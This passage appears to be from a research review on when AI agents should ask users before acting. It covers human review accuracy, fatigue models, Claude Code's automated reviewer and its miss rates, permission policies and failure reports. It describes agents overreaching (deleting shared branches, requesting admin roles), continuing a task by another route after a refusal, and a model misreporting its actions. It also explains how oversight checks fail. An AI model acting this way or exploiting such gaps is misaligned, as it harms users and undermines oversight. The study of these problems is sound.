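The clearest gains from training come from small models in settings where the classical assumptions nearly hold. ALFWorld supplies a list of allowed actions at each step, and a program reports whether the attempt succeeded. The agent can also repeat the same task six times, which would not be practical with a real meeting. Developers can therefore define the decisions in advance and use a large record of outcomes to estimate how good each decision is, much as the designers of Electric Elves could for meetings. An assistant with a command line has no list of allowed actions, and its user may never record whether a deletion was right.

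Trinh and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters using a reward based on Ask-F1, which scores the model's questions instead of a stated probability. They report that it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and that the gains carried over between software and database work. They think the model learned to recognise uncertainty it could not resolve by itself, and not just rules for one subject. If so, this ability might help an assistant with requests its training never covered.

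Developers may also be able to produce training signals for tasks that no program can score. *When and What to Ask* (2026) turns existing question-and-answer datasets into conversations, with a checklist of points for the agent to clarify, and uses the checklist to reward the model. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) has an agent ask only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its tool calls. This resembles the classical comparison between the value of asking and the value of acting, although the agent has to estimate that improvement itself.

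The transfer that Trinh and colleagues report is promising but narrow. Both types of task came from the same benchmark and used the same question tool and method of removing details. Every missing detail had one correct answer, and the simulated colleague always knew it. The user of an office assistant, however, may not have decided what they want, and the assistant may need to ask about a harmful side effect even when the request is complete.

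A stronger test would train an agent on some kinds of work and then give it unfamiliar tools and requests. Some requests would include all the information the agent needed, and some routine-looking steps would have serious consequences that the instructions did not mention. Researchers would vary how much harm mistakes and delays caused. They would also compare attempts at the same task to check that the agent had not just learned which tasks were hard.

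The trained agent would then have to do better overall than an untrained agent with a simple rule, such as asking before every deletion, with questions, delays and mistakes counted against both. If it asked better questions than the untrained model but did no better overall than the rule, developers would have little reason to choose training over the rule.

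## Experiments on how well people review agents' actions

Asking for help does little good if the answer is wrong. Friday's designers assumed that any reply was correct, but the user of a language-model agent often has to judge the agent's work by approving or refusing a tool call.

### How accurate the user has to be

In the calendar example, a correct decision is worth 10, a wrong one is worth −2, and waiting for the user has an expected penalty of 3.8. If the user is right with probability q, asking is worth 12q − 5.8. Acting alone is worth 12p − 2, where p is the assistant's chance of being right. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if q exceeds p by more than 3.8/12, or about 32 percentage points.

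An assistant that succeeds 35% of the time gets 2.2 from acting alone. Asking is worth 6.2 if the user is always right, 3.8 if they are right 80% of the time, and 1.4 if they are right 60% of the time. Asking and acting alone are worth the same when the user is right about 67% of the time. Below that, the assistant does better by acting alone, even if the user would make the better decision.

When the stakes are higher, the user needs a smaller accuracy advantage over the assistant to be worth asking. If the difference between a right and a wrong decision were 120 instead of 12, with the same penalty for waiting, an advantage of about 3 percentage points would be enough.

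A user can answer a permission prompt wrongly by approving a bad action or refusing a good one. Suppose the user approves every correct choice, and rejecting the wrong meeting always leads to cancelling the right one. An assistant that is right 35% of the time would then need a user who catches about half of its mistakes.

### One dangerous command in a long session

The largest experiment on how well people review agents' actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August announcement about the company's coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did no damage because only its text had changed.

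The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). An automated reviewer, a separate program that checks each tool call, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed.

Those figures imply that the testers and the automated reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so adding a human check to the automated one would have made almost no difference. The testers were less likely to refuse the 116 commands that the automated reviewer missed (5%) than the ones it blocked (about 15%).

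Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. This is the most direct evidence that frequent prompts make people's answers worse. But fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall refusal rate, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early on. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw 50 prompts first may have differed from the others, for example in how quickly they clicked.

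Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making automated review the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment that contained none of their own projects, so they had less reason to worry about a destructive command than a developer would at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

The announcement also omits how often the testers and the automated reviewer stopped harmless commands. That rate matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless. Simon Willison, who blogs about software, pointed out that the automated reviewer would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to live systems.

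### Overreach in a simulated day

People did much better in another experiment from the same month. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a scripted day of dealing with an inbox, arranging a trip to the airport and tidying up the travel plans. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request.

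One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreach actions (40%), a far better record than the testers'. They also approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they weren't just refusing everything.

Decisions varied a lot by action. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group refused 68% of the overreach. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user might welcome a phone call they didn't ask for.

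### Why user-written rules protected less

Yan also tested two designs in which people review fewer actions. In one, a model approved eight of the necessary actions by itself and sent the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. The 44 people in this group approved 142 of 308 overreach actions (46%).

In the other design, 35 people set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. This group had the weakest protection, and 148 of 245 overreach actions (60%) went ahead.

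The main reason is that the rules seldom decided in advance whether an action could go ahead. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Even for private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". In the scripted day, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions in that category and no necessary ones, although participants could not have known this when they chose.

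The "ask" rules sent 199 overreach actions back to the participants, who approved 133 of them (67%). Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

That 67% is partly due to who saw the prompts. People who chose "never" for deletions saw no prompts about them, and they would probably have refused deletions if asked. But this can't explain the whole difference, because the 60% overall figure counts the actions that "never" rules blocked and is still 20 points higher than the figure for the group that reviewed everything.

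Yan can't say why the rule-writers approved more. Perhaps writing rules had already made them feel protected, but the experiment didn't test this. In 24 of 56 cases, participants approved an overreach action after saying in an earlier questionnaire that an assistant should never take such an action unasked. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control of the assistant, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how well a design protects them.

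Nineteen of the 35 rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar without them. The rules did reduce the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. However, the time saved was too small to distinguish from chance once the time spent writing the rules was subtracted.

An "ask" rule postpones the decision, so the protection it gives depends on how well the user decides later.

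### Why the two experiments disagree

The testers refused 14% of dangerous commands, while Yan's participants refused 60% of overreach when they reviewed every action. Expertise doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the people with no software background did better. The experiments differed in several other ways that could explain it.

Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Coding agents' prompts often show only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 failure reports to prompts that show commands instead of their effects. For example, a request to run a setup script may look routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

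*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the information in a prompt. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but several steps earlier the agent had copied raw invoice data into the file.

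Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious. They approved 55% of the malicious proposals when the prompt gave a short description of the action. This fell to 43% when the prompt gave the action's exact details, and to 33% when it also showed the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. The rate was 24% when the prompt included a statement of what the action would bring about, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", but the drop from 33% to 24% could be due to chance.

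The statement of consequences worked better than the short description, but it raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approval of harmless actions from 92% to 86%.

Better information could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it. Even with the short description, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of malicious proposals, about three times the testers' rate.

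Bad actions were also much more common in these two experiments, so reviewers who noticed them had a reason to keep looking. Half of Hossain and colleagues' proposals and seven of Yan's 18 actions were bad, whereas each tester saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found some evidence that this alertness fades quickly. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent whose work was sometimes faulty. Some faults caused a visible test failure, while others passed the tests and could be noticed only by examining the code. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults (39%). They fixed 12 of 24 when the previous task had failed visibly, but only one of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden fault. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of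 the drop is very uncertain.

Participants gave high confidence ratings in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a hidden fault. Asking reviewers how sure they were would therefore have given little warning of these mistakes. Time was a better sign. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

The testers also had coding work to do, while Yan's participants only had to supervise. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), participants concentrated on realistic tasks, like the testers, and only 8.6% of 303 people noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. Yan's questionnaire may also have made people more alert, since it asked them beforehand about an assistant that bought extras, deleted old records or read private messages without being told to.

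No experiment has varied all these conditions separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Everyday use of an agent is probably closer to the testers' sessions, because prompts are frequent, danger is rare and the user is trying to finish something else. But real users have their own files and money at stake. Designers can use plain descriptions in any setting.

The table applies the rates from these experiments to the calendar assistant that is right 35% of the time, for which acting alone is worth 2.2. It assumes that refusing a bad action always leads to the correct decision, refusing a good one always leads to a wrong decision, and the testers would have approved every good action.

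| Reviewers | Good actions approved | Bad actions refused | Accuracy of the final decision | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 100% (assumed) | 14% | 44% | −0.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 92% | 45% | 61% | 1.6 |
| Yan, every action reviewed | 94% | 60% | 72% | 2.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues, statement of consequences | 86% | 76% | 79% | 3.7 |

The same assistant should act without asking the reviewers in the top two rows, but should ask those in the bottom two. The rates come from very different tasks, so they can't predict how well any particular user would do. But they vary enough that a developer who knew the agent's decision quality exactly, but had to guess the user's, could still choose wrongly between having the agent act and having it ask.

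### When each question makes the next answer worse

The 2002 model gives the person a decision quality that can change with time, but not with the number of questions they have already answered. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, adds that dependence. A reviewer's reliability, r, falls with the number of requests so far, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C requests. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

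Turan applied this formula to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and a program sent those above a threshold to the simulated reviewer. If the threshold is low, the reviewer sees nearly everything and tires, but raising it lets more of the dangerous actions run without review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
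|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is less safe than reviewing about two-thirds. These figures are simulated. The risk scores are real outputs, but Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to anyone's behaviour. Turan acknowledges that some lower rate beats full review largely because the simulation assumes that reviewers tire.

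The paper also measures how much reviewers agree about which actions are risky, but its three reviewers are a language model playing different characters. They agreed only moderately. The pragmatic character considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. If people differ as much, the answer counted as right for a permission prompt will depend on who is asked.

Experiments with people give mixed support for the fatigue curve. The testers' refusal rate fell by about 12 percentage points after 50 prompts, but it started at 17%, far below the perfect accuracy in the formula. Yan found no sign of fatigue over a much shorter session. People who reviewed all 18 actions refused slightly more overreach than those who reviewed ten.

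The formula can still show how much fatigue would matter to the calendar assistant. Suppose the assistant faces 100 decisions in a day, and its user's accuracy follows the curve with a capacity of 25. The user is then right about the first 25 requests, and their accuracy falls below 67% at the 42nd. The table gives the average value per decision. In the last two rows, the assistant can tell which decisions it is likely to get right. It has a 95% chance of being right on 20 decisions and a 20% chance on the other 80, which still averages 35%.

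| What the assistant does | If the user is always right | If the user tires |
|---|---|---|
| Acts alone on all 100 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Asks about all 100 | 6.2 | 0.9 |
| Asks about the first 41, then acts alone | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Acts on its 20 best, asks about the other 80 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Acts on its 20 best, asks about 49, then acts on the remaining 31 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Asking about everything is much better than acting alone if the user never tires, but worse if the user does. The best policy in the right-hand column asks fewer than half as many questions. It also uses the assistant's ability to recognise its better decisions, so that it asks about the ones most likely to be wrong.

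In a model with fatigue, each question makes the user's later answers worse. To decide whether to ask, the assistant therefore has to predict how many questions it will want to ask later in the day and how important they will be, which is hard when nobody has listed the decisions in advance. All 100 decisions in the table have the same stakes. If they didn't, the assistant would need to save some of the user's attention for more important decisions, such as one about a meeting with the division director that might not come up until the afternoon.

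### Asking only when a program detects a risk

One way to save reviewers' attention is to have a program look for risky actions and ask only about those. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 450 people. An agent spoke for each participant in a simulated group chat, either with colleagues about work or with relatives about a trip. Participants had supplied real personal information and marked what they wanted to keep private.

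One group of participants had to approve every message from the agent. In a second group, the agent sent everything by itself, and in a third, it asked for approval only when a separate model detected sensitive information. In the third group, 68% correctly recognised whether the agent's messages had leaked private information, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who approved none. The third group also reported more control than the group that approved everything, although it reviewed fewer messages.

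Each level of autonomy had about 150 people, so a six-point gap between the two groups with prompts could easily be chance. The result is still evidence against the idea that more prompts always make people notice more. But the people whose agent sent everything could recognise a leak only after the others in the chat had seen it, which was too late to stop it.

Selective asking also depends on the detector. When Zhang and colleagues checked 2,250 messages, they found that their detector had caught about 84% of disclosures, missing 61, and had raised only three false alarms. An agent that asks only after an alert sends the missed disclosures without approval. If a user who reviews every message would stop 62% of leaks, a user who sees only the detected leaks would have to stop about 74% of them to do as well. That may be achievable if prompts are rare and the risk is easy to see, but the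 experiment didn't measure it.

Developers can also schedule checks based on expected time instead of risk. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's comparison of expected utilities from a single decision to a task with many steps. Its model places checkpoints to minimise the total expected time, including the time to confirm the work, find an error, correct it and redo the steps that followed. In a test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with these checkpoints than with a check only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the checkpoints.

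Scheduled checks suit work that a user can redo, such as filling in a spreadsheet. They may come too late for an action that affects other people, such as cancelling a meeting.

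## Usage records and failure reports from deployed agents

In the experiments on reviewers, researchers knew in advance which actions were bad, but nobody labels actions in ordinary use. Usage records can therefore show how often agents stop or users step in, but they rarely show whether they did so at the right time.

### When the agent stops and when users interrupt

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic examined what ends a turn in Claude Code, its coding agent. A turn is a stretch of work that lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. For privacy reasons, a model sorted 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions by cause. The table lists the most common causes.

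| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
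| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of these stops hand over a decision. An agent that asks for a test result needs information, and an agent without a password can't continue whatever it decides. Stops to get approval before acting, which make up 11% of the total, are the closest match to a classical transfer of control. Offering a choice between approaches also leaves a decision to the user, but that decision may be about design, with little risk either way.

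Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may be asking needless questions or stopping at the wrong moments. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes anything, may also affect the count.

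Another, simpler explanation is that complex tasks probably take more steps, so even an agent that stopped at random would ask more often during them. The study counts only the stops that happened. To rule this explanation out, someone would have to examine a sample of steps, including those where the agent carried on, and judge whether each one needed a question.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic suggests that new users approve each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

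This kind of transfer differs from that in the 2002 model, where the agent asks and waits for a reply. A user who has turned off approvals has to notice the problem without being asked. The higher interruption rate suggests that many experienced users still watch the agent, but it doesn't show that they stop the harmful actions, since many interruptions have nothing to do with risk. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

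The same study covers software that other companies build on Claude. On the simplest tasks, 87% of tool calls had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise a smaller share of the actions on the tasks where the agent asks the most questions.

### Approving actions and rejecting plans

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, according to production data Anthropic published in August 2026. The company thinks many people approve single actions by reflex. That would fit its experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who refused only about 14% of dangerous commands.

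The 97% approval rate alone is not enough to establish how well users review prompts. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for harmful actions, and refuse 30. The approval rate is 97% whether they refuse all the harmful actions or refuse 30 harmless ones and approve every harmful one.

The rejection rate for plans is equally hard to interpret, because a user may reject a sound plan to get a different design. But it does show that people don't approve everything the agent proposes. A plan sets out a purpose and several steps together, so users can compare it with what they wanted more easily than they could a single command. Plans are probably also rarer than permission prompts, so people may be less tired of them. The data can't separate these explanations.

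Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. About 62% have at some point either turned off permission checks or told the program not to ask again about command-line actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The 97% therefore covers only actions that users had not already exempted.

Anthropic also compared harm in sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with an automated reviewer. This is some evidence that manual approval isn't safer than automated review. But users chose their own settings, and the safety system may flag a different share of sessions under each one, so the percentages don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

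The August data doesn't show whether the model stops at the right moments. The surrounding code triggers permission prompts, so approval records can't show which tool calls the model would have asked about on its own.

### A decision hidden among routine steps

Usage records begin with a stop or a prompt, after something has already identified a decision. In Electric Elves, the designers identified decisions in advance, so Friday never had to work out whether ordering lunch was one.

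Few of a language-model agent's tool calls need anyone else's authority. Of nearly a million calls that Anthropic sampled from other companies' software, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and those have to be picked out from the rest. Anthropic judged each call in isolation and could not reconstruct the longer sequences they belonged to, so it may have missed actions that were risky only because of earlier calls.

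Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code. Programmers keep some branches on their own computers and share others through a server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the ones to remove, and issued a command to delete them.

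Each step follows naturally from the one before. Listing the branches and choosing a pattern change nothing, and the deletion then looks like the last step of a task the user requested. But by deleting the branches, the agent also decides that the user meant to include the shared ones and has the right to delete work that may belong to colleagues. Until then, the agent had only been working out which branches were old.

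Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the calendar example, and the agent is 95% sure that it has identified the old branches correctly. If it considers only that probability, acting is worth 12 × 0.95 − 2, or 9.4, and asking is worth 6.2, so it deletes the branches. But if there is only a 60% chance that the user meant the shared branches, the deletion is at most 60% likely to be right. Acting is then worth at most 5.2, so the agent should ask.

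The agent could make this mistake even if it were perfectly calibrated about the age of every branch, because it has calculated the value of the wrong decision. Losing a colleague's work would also do far more harm than the calendar payoffs reflect, so the agent has more reason to ask.

Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, such as an agent believing that a shared branch is its own, from overeagerness, in which the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve. Better information about who owns a branch would prevent the honest mistake, but it might not stop an overeager agent, which can know all the relevant facts and still treat the user's goal as permission for any step that serves it.

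An agent can overreach even when the request is clear. In its August announcement, Anthropic describes an incident inside the company in which a user asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing records. The agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

### Recognising permission

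That reviewer, itself a language model, reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, a request to clean up branches does not authorise a mass deletion.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, but with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

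This reviewer was better at recognising dangerous actions than at judging whether anyone had authorised them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission for an action the user had not approved. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

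The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may be better or worse at catching than the overreach in these cases.

### What public failure reports add

Public reports cover failures beyond those in one company's records. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from software projects' bug trackers, and the rest from social media, forums, blogs and a vulnerability database. The paper excludes duplicates and cases where the user explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without showing any harm from it.

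In 76 reports, the agent pursued the wrong goal, in some cases deleting files it had been told to archive or rename. In 50 reports, the agent understood the task but went beyond its scope, much as in the branch example. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of a project's code.

In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. An agent that doesn't recognise harm after causing it is unlikely to have recognised beforehand that there was a decision to make. In 40% of the cases where the outcome was known, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

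These percentages describe failures that someone chose to report. An agent that noticed a risky deletion and asked about it would leave nothing to report, so 68% is not the chance that an agent will miss a harmful action. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where their awareness was known, but this is probably an overestimate too, because people can't report damage they haven't found. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and OpenAI's Codex in 61, but no one can say which fails more often without knowing how much people used each product.

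The reports are better evidence about what can go wrong. One well-documented case is enough to show that a list of decisions is incomplete, and many of these cases began with an ordinary request. The paper also attributes 130 reports partly to fixed permission policies, because designers could not predict which files an agent would need for each task.

### What users think they have permitted

Usage logs and failure reports rarely explain what a user believed they were approving. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 77% said they checked more carefully when asked for permission to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98% said they were more willing to grant read-only access.

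Besides considering the type of action, about two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to an entire workspace but asked it to change only one project, and the agent changed others as well. This broke no access rule, so a system that checked only those rules would not have asked for approval, even though the user had not agreed to every change the agent could make in the workspace.

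A refusal can be just as unclear. After another interviewee turned down several requests, the agent stopped asking but continued the task in some other way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach was consistent with the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. In Friday's case, the user's answer settled the decision itself, such as whether they would attend a meeting, but when a user refuses a tool call, the same decision can come up again a few steps later as a different call.

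The study also warns against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and interviewees described clicking through familiar prompts or skipping review when under pressure to deliver. An assistant that used those approvals to learn when to act alone would partly be learning when its user was tired or busy.

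The survey is a weak measure of behaviour. About 70% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with how testers behaved when a dangerous command appeared. The researchers recruited people through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may include unusually many people with strong opinions about permissions. The interviews are more useful as a source of people's reasons, such as expecting one action from a request and getting another.

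### When the agent's own account is unreliable

After something goes wrong, a user might ask the agent what it did, but might not be able to trust its answer. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model did not accurately disclose its actions in some internal tests. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform without checking back.

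The same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. This may be another form of the recognition problem, since a missing permission and a failed command both prevent an agent from finishing, but it should work around only the failed command.

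Both articles draw on the same *Wall Street Journal* report, and neither gives a failure rate. The evidence comes from tests before release, so it doesn't show how often deployed agents behave this way. It is still a good reason for developers to keep a separate record of tool calls.

### Where workflow authors place human checks

Recognising a decision should be easier when someone has set out all the steps in advance. Users of n8n, a platform for connecting language models to services such as email and databases, do this by drawing each workflow as a diagram. The points at which the workflow can affect the outside world are therefore visible before it runs. In this respect a workflow is closer to Electric Elves than to an agent with a command line.

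Few workflow authors use that opportunity to add a human check. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public workflows and traced the route from each model's output to any external action, such as sending a message.

| Route from the model's output | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A person must approve on at least one route to an external action | 167 | 2.8% |
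| Output passes through program logic, such as a condition or format check, before an action | 2,509 | 41.8% |
| Output leads to an action with neither kind of check | 1,592 | 26.5% |
| No route to an external action found | 1,363 | 22.7% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.2% |

Even among the 4,268 workflows with a route to an external action, only about 4% included human approval. This figure may overstate the protection, because a workflow counted if any of its routes included approval. It may also be too low, because the researchers searched only six steps beyond each model and counted only explicit signs of approval.

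Many of the unchecked actions may be harmless, such as sending a summary to the author's own chat channel. The collection consists of public templates, many of which may be tutorials or demonstrations. It shows their designs but not what happened when anyone ran them, so it can't establish how often a missing check led to harm.

One of the templates closely resembles a classical transfer-of-control strategy. It sends a model's draft to a person by chat or email and publishes the draft if the person approves. If no reply arrives in time, it passes the decision to a manager. This is H with a time limit, followed by a second person instead of the agent. The author could design it because they knew from the start that the decision would be whether to publish a particular draft.

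Another template, for handling invoices, defines the decision a person must make but can still fail to detect when that decision is needed. The model extracts amounts and supplier names from scanned text. A program then checks the format, looks for duplicates, compares the result with existing records, and sends ambiguous matches to a person. But a wrong amount in the right format might pass these checks and enter the database without review. Tang and colleagues point out that such checks don't confirm that the extracted details match the original invoice.

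### Labelling tools by consequence

For an agent that chooses its own steps, a designer could try to restore a finite list by grouping actions by what they do. Even if the agent had hundreds of tools, its user could set one rule for everything that spends money and another for everything that deletes data.

Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. A language model reads each tool's name, description and input format, then labels what the tool can do, how sensitive its data is, and whether it affects anything beyond the user's environment. When the agent calls a tool, the program applies the user's rules to these labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

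To test the labels, three people independently classified 120 tools. Yan used 20 to refine the model's instructions and held out the other 100. The model's full set of action labels matched the human set for 69.0% of the held-out tools. It identified the main action for 90.0%, so many of its errors involved secondary effects, such as notifying someone when a record changes. The test deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the results would probably be better on a typical selection.

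The labels were also unstable for difficult cases. When Yan classified ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs, while the labels for ten clear tools never changed. Two users with the same rules and tools could therefore get different protection.

In a simulation in which users chose "never" for a category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked, and it stopped 4% of the tools it should have allowed. When it sent uncertain cases to the user instead, 11% of the tools in the blocked category could still run without review, and unnecessary interventions rose to 7%. Asking the user about uncertain cases can't catch a wrong label when the model is confident in it. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

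Even perfect labels would solve only part of the problem, because they describe a tool rather than a particular call. A tool for deleting branches gets the same label whether the agent is removing its own temporary branch or a colleague's work, so a rule of "ask" interrupts the user in both cases and a rule of "allow" permits both. A command-line tool is harder to label because one label has to cover every command the agent might run. In Yan's user experiment, most people chose "ask" for most categories, which means they would still have to decide when the agent is about to act.

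Labels can therefore give the designer a short list of types of consequence, but they can't determine when an individual call needs someone's authority. That depends on the request, the target and who owns it. Claude Code's automated reviewer uses some of this context, but it judges each call afresh and can be wrong.

A program can avoid some of these judgements by waiting to see what an action does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tests with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but the user could still reject them. This works for files on the user's computer, but it can't restore a shared branch once the server has deleted it, so the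 agent or the program around it must still recognise that decision beforehand.

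## Which early design lessons current systems keep

The Electric Elves team learned from the failures of Friday, the project's assistant agent, that an agent should not wait indefinitely for its user or take a risky action because the user is silent. It should also gain time with little disruption, plan its requests together and obey the user's limits. Coding agents now face the same problems. Claude Code's auto mode is one of the few deployed designs with a detailed public description and published error rates.

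### How auto mode reviews an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether the agent's actions can go ahead. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reported its launch on 24 March 2026. Anthropic made it the default for individual and team plans in August, and its documentation from November lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

Fixed code handles the simplest tool calls. It lets the agent read and search files, and edit files in the project folder, where the user can later check the changes and restore earlier versions. It also applies any narrow permission rules the user has written. Nearly everything else, including command-line actions and web requests, goes to the reviewer before it runs.

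The reviewer first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it answers "block", it reasons through the same material before giving a final verdict. Most calls pass the first stage, so the slower second stage seldom runs.

The reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic tested two alternatives. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

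The chosen design also has a drawback. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Attempts to send out private data missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
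| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
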